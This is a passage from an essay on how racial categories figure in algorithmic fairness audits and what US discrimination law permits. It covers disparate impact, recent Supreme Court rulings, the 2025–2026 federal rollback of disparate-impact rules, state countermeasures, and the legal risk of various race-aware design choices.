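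The strongest reply is that people often discriminate by the existing categories rather than by the traits. Suppose a landlord refuses everyone he takes to be Black and accepts everyone else. He gets applications from 60 darker-skinned and 40 lighter-skinned Black people, 100 white people and 20 dark-skinned people from southern India.

| Audit compares | Refusal rates | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Darker and lighter skin | 60/80 = 75% and 40/140 = 29% | 46 points |
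| Black and everyone else | 100/100 = 100% and 0/120 = 0% | 100 points |

The audit by skin tone misses more than half of the gap because this landlord does not care about skin tone itself. American law once worked the same way. Homer Plessy had to leave the white carriage because of his racial category, not his complexion. Howell and Emerson's comparison also suggests that category matters more than complexion, since self-identified race explained more inequality than the alternatives did.

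Skin tone still matters within the racial category, as the studies of schools and criminal justice show, so an American auditor has good reason to record both race and skin tone. The proposal by Doh and colleagues allows this, since communities can add whatever is relevant locally. Black renters asked what makes landlords turn them away might well say it is being seen as Black. The racial category would then return to the dataset as one trait among several, with a clearer account of why it is included.

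## What United States law allows

A lender whose dataset records race could use that information to check its decisions, train its software or set a separate standard for each racial group. American law treats these uses very differently, partly because of an old disagreement about what equality law is for.

### Two principles behind equality law

Xiang's *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* describes two principles, using terms from the legal scholars Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel. Under anti-classification, treating people differently because of a protected attribute such as race is discrimination, whichever group benefits. Under anti-subordination, the law should dismantle hierarchies between groups, even if that requires officials to consider race.

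Anti-classification suits the view that race is an attribute. If race is a fact about a person that has no bearing on whether they will repay a loan, a lender should not consider it. The view that race is a status, or a position in a ranking, suits anti-subordination, because a lender can entrench that ranking without using data on race. On this view, judges have to examine how the lender's decisions affect the ranking.

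Suppose the lenders Ash and Birch got their opposite gaps by giving bonus points to one race, Ash to white applicants and Birch to Black ones. Both policies are equally wrong under anti-classification, which applies the same way to every race, but Ash's is much worse than Birch's under anti-subordination.

A person's view of race does not fully determine which legal principle they support. Someone who agrees with Benthall and Haynes that official labels strengthen the racial ranking could support a ban on classification to weaken that ranking. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) write in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* that machine-learning researchers have mostly followed anti-classification and neglected anti-subordination.

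### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and strict scrutiny

In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Kim (2022) explains the main legal tests using Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. Disparate treatment usually means intentional discrimination. A worker has to show that race was a motivating factor in a decision, or that the decision would have been different without it.

Disparate impact needs no proof of intent. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1971, in a case about a North Carolina power company that required a high-school diploma for jobs from which it had previously barred Black workers. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. A case against the company that takes 15 points off for attending Eastfield, the historically Black college, would have three stages:

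1. Rejected applicants show that the penalty excludes a much larger share of Black applicants than of white ones.
2. The company shows that the penalty is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, for example because Eastfield graduates perform worse.
3. The applicants can still win by showing that the company refused another method, such as a short work test, that would serve it as well and exclude fewer Black applicants.

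The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds only government bodies and does not cover disparate impact. When a government body classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a method narrowly tailored to it. Few policies pass this test, which is the same whichever race benefits. The Supreme Court has held that discrimination by society in general does not justify a racial classification, though a government body's own past discrimination sometimes does.

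### Court rulings since 2023

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. According to *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means*, the Court found that the benefits the universities claimed for diversity were too hard to measure, and that their policies relied on stereotypes and harmed applicants they did not favour. Chief Justice John Roberts called admissions "zero-sum", meaning that favouring one applicant disadvantages another. The Court held that organisations receiving federal money face the same limits as the government, so the ruling also covers many private institutions.

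Roberts also criticised the universities' racial categories because "Asian" combined people from South and East Asia, "Hispanic" was arbitrary, and applicants from the Middle East had no clear place. Fairness researchers make similar complaints about their own data. Roberts did allow universities to consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, as long as they judge each applicant as an individual. Universities can therefore consider an applicant's experience of the racial ranking, but not their position in it alone.

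In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that majority-group plaintiffs do not need extra evidence to bring a Title VII claim, because the statute protects individuals, whatever group they belong to. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that her employer had passed her over for a lesbian colleague and then replaced her with a gay man. Lower courts had required her to show "background circumstances" suggesting that this was the unusual employer who discriminates against the majority.

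The former requirement was a mild version of the status view because it treated discrimination against the higher-ranked group as less likely. A white applicant rejected by a language model that favors Black candidates must now meet the same standard of proof as a Black applicant rejected by one that favors white candidates.

Private funders face limits too. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped the Fearless Fund, a venture-capital firm, from running a contest that offered $20,000 grants only to businesses owned by Black women. The court relied on a law that Congress first passed in 1866 to give freed slaves the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". Although the wording names the higher-ranked group, courts apply the law to people of every race.

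### The federal retreat from disparate impact

While these rulings restrict the use of race, the Trump administration has been removing rules against neutral practices that have unequal results. Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, directs agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026) quotes the order's premise that equal treatment "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes".

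| Area | Main federal change | Main protection that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | Since 21 July 2026, federal credit rules no longer recognise disparate impact | State law, and housing law for mortgages |
| Housing | In January 2026 the housing department proposed deleting its rules | A 2015 Supreme Court ruling |
| Hiring | In June 2026 the Justice Department called the federal guidelines unconstitutional | The text of Title VII |
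| Federally funded programmes | Several departments have dropped their rules | The ban on intentional discrimination |

An agency can repeal its own regulations but not an act of Congress, so the effect differs between areas. It is large in lending, because the Supreme Court had never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact and lenders' liability depended heavily on a regulation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed that regulation in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Kudlacek (2026), in *Disparate Impact Final Rule*, quotes the CFPB's reasoning that the act's wording does not authorise such claims and that earlier officials had relied only on its legislative history. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact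 liability provisions* (2026).

The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community lenders and developers sued in October 2026 to overturn the change. Their lawsuit also challenges the narrowing of a ban on discouraging people from applying for credit (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Before it was narrowed, the ban stopped lenders from deliberately avoiding Black neighbourhoods when they advertised or opened branches.

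The federal housing department has proposed repealing its disparate impact rules and leaving the issue to the courts (HUD, 2026). The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, so repeal would not abolish them. According to Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, repeal would make them more complicated to bring.

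The Justice Department objected to hiring guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, arguing that they ignore intent and push employers to make decisions based on race. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, lists the changes the department wants. An employer would only have to show that a practice was rational or helpful for a valid purpose. Applicants would have to show that the practice, and no outside factor, caused the gap between groups, and name an alternative that works equally well. The Eastfield penalty would probably be legal under these changes, since a company can nearly always give some reason for caring about a candidate's college.

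This opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind judges, and rejected applicants can still sue under Title VII. In October the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, which are the source of the four-fifths rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The rollback of disparate impact rules may be most complete for programmes that receive federal money. Private citizens have not been able to sue these programmes for disparate impact under the main statute since 2001, so enforcement depended on agencies. The Justice Department dropped its rule in December 2025, according to NAA's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. The Transportation Department did the same in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026),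 and the Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

### What states have done

Many states are moving the other way. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which tells residents and businesses that disparate-impact law still applies and that a president cannot rewrite acts of Congress. New Jersey adopted detailed rules in December 2025 that cover hiring, housing and lending, according to Sheppard Mullin's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules*. The lenders' association AFSA, in its *September White Paper* (2026), lists Illinois and New Jersey among the states that have preserved or strengthened disparate-impact liability, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled.

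In 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general applied this law in a settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company whose software had used the average default rate at each applicant's college. The state said this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, much as the Eastfield penalty would. The settlement requires the company to test all its AI lending models for fairness, according to Paul Hastings' *Disparate Impact Lives*.

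Some laws deal with automated decisions. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish yearly audits that compare selection rates by race and sex. Since January 2026 Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI with a discriminatory effect, or to use postcodes as a proxy for a protected class. Colorado passed a broader act in 2024, requiring "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination, but postponed it. As passed, the act did not count as discrimination efforts to widen a pool of applicants to redress past discrimination, an exception in the spirit of anti-subordination. In December 2025 President Trump criticised the act in an executive order against state AI laws, saying it might force models to produce false results.

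Private lawsuits also continue. The 15 legal actions that Chien and colleagues studied include one in which tenants in Massachusetts settled with the screening company SafeRent and one in which homeowners accused the insurer State Farm of using software that subjected Black customers' claims to more scrutiny.

### Ranking design choices by legal risk

No court has ruled on most of the methods that fairness researchers propose, so any ranking involves some guesswork. This one relies mainly on the rulings above and on Kim, who wrote before the Harvard and Ames decisions.

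| Design choice | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing results by race | Low | The audit itself decides nobody's case |
| Using race in training only | Uncertain | Much depends on the designer's aim |
| Neutral criteria chosen for their racial effect | Uncertain | Two lines of Supreme Court cases conflict |
| Race-like groups used in decisions | High | Skin colour and national origin are also protected |
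| Race-specific thresholds | Very high | Equal scores lead to different decisions because of race |

Courts distinguish collecting racial data from using it to decide who gets something. Kim cites a failed lawsuit against the race question on the census. But an audit may produce evidence against the company that commissioned it, and Xiang reports that fear of liability has kept developers from measuring bias. The federal retreat from disparate impact reduces the legal risk of a bad audit result, but it also gives companies less reason to audit.

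A company's response to an audit matters more than the audit itself. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because nearly everyone it would have promoted was white. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the firefighters who had passed. Kim reads the case as protecting people who had studied for an announced exam, which leaves employers free to design a fairer exam next time. On this reading, a developer can switch hospital software from predicting cost to predicting illness, even if a racial gap prompted the change.

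#### Race in training only

A designer can use race while training a program and withhold it when the program makes decisions. Training could, for example, penalise racial gaps in approval rates. Several sellers of hiring software advertise this as a way to comply with the law.

Kim thinks the method's legality depends on how it is used. Removing an input because it reflects racist customer reviews is easy to defend. Removing inputs automatically until the approval rates match looks more like a quota. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton and colleagues warn that a powerful program may learn to recognise race from other columns and treat people differently on that basis.

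#### Neutral criteria

Texas guarantees places at its public universities to top students from every high school. Because many Texas high schools are segregated, the rule leads to the admission of more Black and Hispanic students. It does not mention race, but legislators adopted it partly for that effect.

One line of cases applies the motive test to neutral rules that harm a racial group. Another lets officials use race only if neutral methods would not work, which suggests that neutral methods are allowed. Deborah Hellman argues in *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* that the Constitution separately forbids treating people differently by race and intending to harm them. A neutral plan to include more Black students does neither, but choosing postcodes to exclude them involves an intent to harm.

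An opponent would reply that admissions are zero-sum, so a plan to include some applicants is also a plan to exclude others. This argument came up in a dispute over new admissions rules at a selective school in Virginia, where challengers said the school board wanted racial balance. They lost on appeal, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. Concurring opinions in the Harvard case seem to support Hellman, since Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that governments can still act against the effects of past discrimination without classifying by race. The Justice Department takes a harder line, and in 2025 it warned federally funded organisations against choosing neutral criteria, such as targeting particular places, as substitutes for race.

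#### Race-like groups and thresholds

Discrimination law probably still applies when a method sorts people into race-like groups without using racial labels. Title VII and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protect colour and national origin as well as race, and the proposed method uses facts about both. Using ancestry is no safer. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Hawaiian rule that let only descendants of the islands' early inhabitants vote for certain officials, because the rule used ancestry as a proxy for race. A lender could still use race-like groups in an audit, but using them to set approval rates would carry nearly the same legal risk as using race.

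Race-specific thresholds are the easiest method to challenge. If a lender requires a score of 600 from white applicants and 580 from Black ones, a white applicant who scores 590 can show that race made the difference. Title VII expressly forbids different cut-offs by race on employment tests. The standard way to achieve equal opportunity, as Hardt and colleagues define it, may require such thresholds.

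The law used to leave more room for exceptions. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed a company to reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers until their share of its skilled jobs matched their share of the local workforce. Black workers held under 2 percent of those jobs but made up 39 percent of the workforce. The Court approved the plan because it was temporary and aimed, like Title VII, "to break down old patterns of racial segregation and hierarchy". That wording comes close to stating the status view. Neither the Harvard nor the Ames decision overruled *Weber*, but their reasoning makes it risky to rely on as a defence.

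Credit law had its own exception, which let lenders run special programmes for disadvantaged groups, and some chose borrowers partly by race. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* describes new limits on this practice, and NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* argues that the limits practically end such programmes at for-profit lenders.

### Is a race-aware algorithm affirmative action?

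Some legal scholars assume that using race to correct an algorithm is discrimination and then look for a justification that courts will accept. Jason Bent relies on the *Weber* decision. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang suggest that a government body could measure the effects of its own past discrimination and correct for that amount.

Kim objects that this concedes too much. Past discrimination by a particular agency is hard to prove, and few agencies will gather evidence against themselves. More importantly, many corrections treat nobody worse because of race, so they need no justification. If supervisors underrate Black employees who are equally productive, leaving those ratings out of the training data takes nothing from white employees that they were entitled to.

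Kim adds that a program has no single correct version, because developers can often build several that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Removing even one person from the training data can change the result for someone else. A rejected applicant therefore cannot easily show that he would have succeeded if the developer had ignored race. But the existence of several versions can help people who sue for disparate impact, because an equally accurate version with a smaller racial gap is the kind of alternative they need at the third stage.

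Kim's argument is convincing for changes to data and prediction targets, but less so for programs that use each person's race when making a decision. For example, housing problems might predict reoffending less well for Black defendants, so a program might need to use a defendant's race to weigh those problems properly. Kim thinks this can be lawful because race alone does not decide the result. But such a program would fail the flip test, and many judges would reject it for that reason alone. Roberts's zero-sum reasoning also makes it harder to argue that a reduced chance of success is not an injury.

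### Where the law blocks the status view

An institution may find out which racial group its decisions disadvantage and look for a race-neutral rule that helps that group. But it generally may not treat a person better because they belong to the lower-ranked group. This rules out most of the asymmetric proposals for lending and hiring whenever the benefit depends on race, including lower cut-offs for Black applicants and extra loans to make up for past exclusion. Ben Green's reforms, such as counting rent payments as evidence of creditworthiness, remain possible.

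One defence of the bar is that Birch's rejected white applicants could claim equal treatment. Another is that judges are badly placed to rank groups. Justice Lewis Powell wrote in 1978 that the white "majority" is made up of minorities, many of which have suffered discrimination, and that courts have no principled way to decide which groups deserve special protection. Zou and Cheryan's two scales give this argument some support.

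Critics reply that the bar treats different cases as if they were the same. In 1995 Justice John Paul Stevens accused the Court of ignoring the difference between a "No Trespassing" sign and a welcome mat. In the Harvard case, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that "ignoring race will not equalize a society that is racially unequal." Powell's objection is also weaker for Black and white Americans, whose relative positions are clearer than those of most other pairs of groups.

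Even a good defence of this bar would not justify abandoning disparate impact, which does not require anyone to decide by race. The administration answers that companies decide by race anyway because they fear lawsuits. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported that the Federal Trade Commission gave this reason when it stopped bringing such cases in August 2026. The concern is reasonable, since the simplest way to avoid a complaint about a racial gap is to make the numbers match across races. But a company can also defend a practice it needs or adopt a better one, and the hospital software's developer removed most of a racial gap without using race in any decision.
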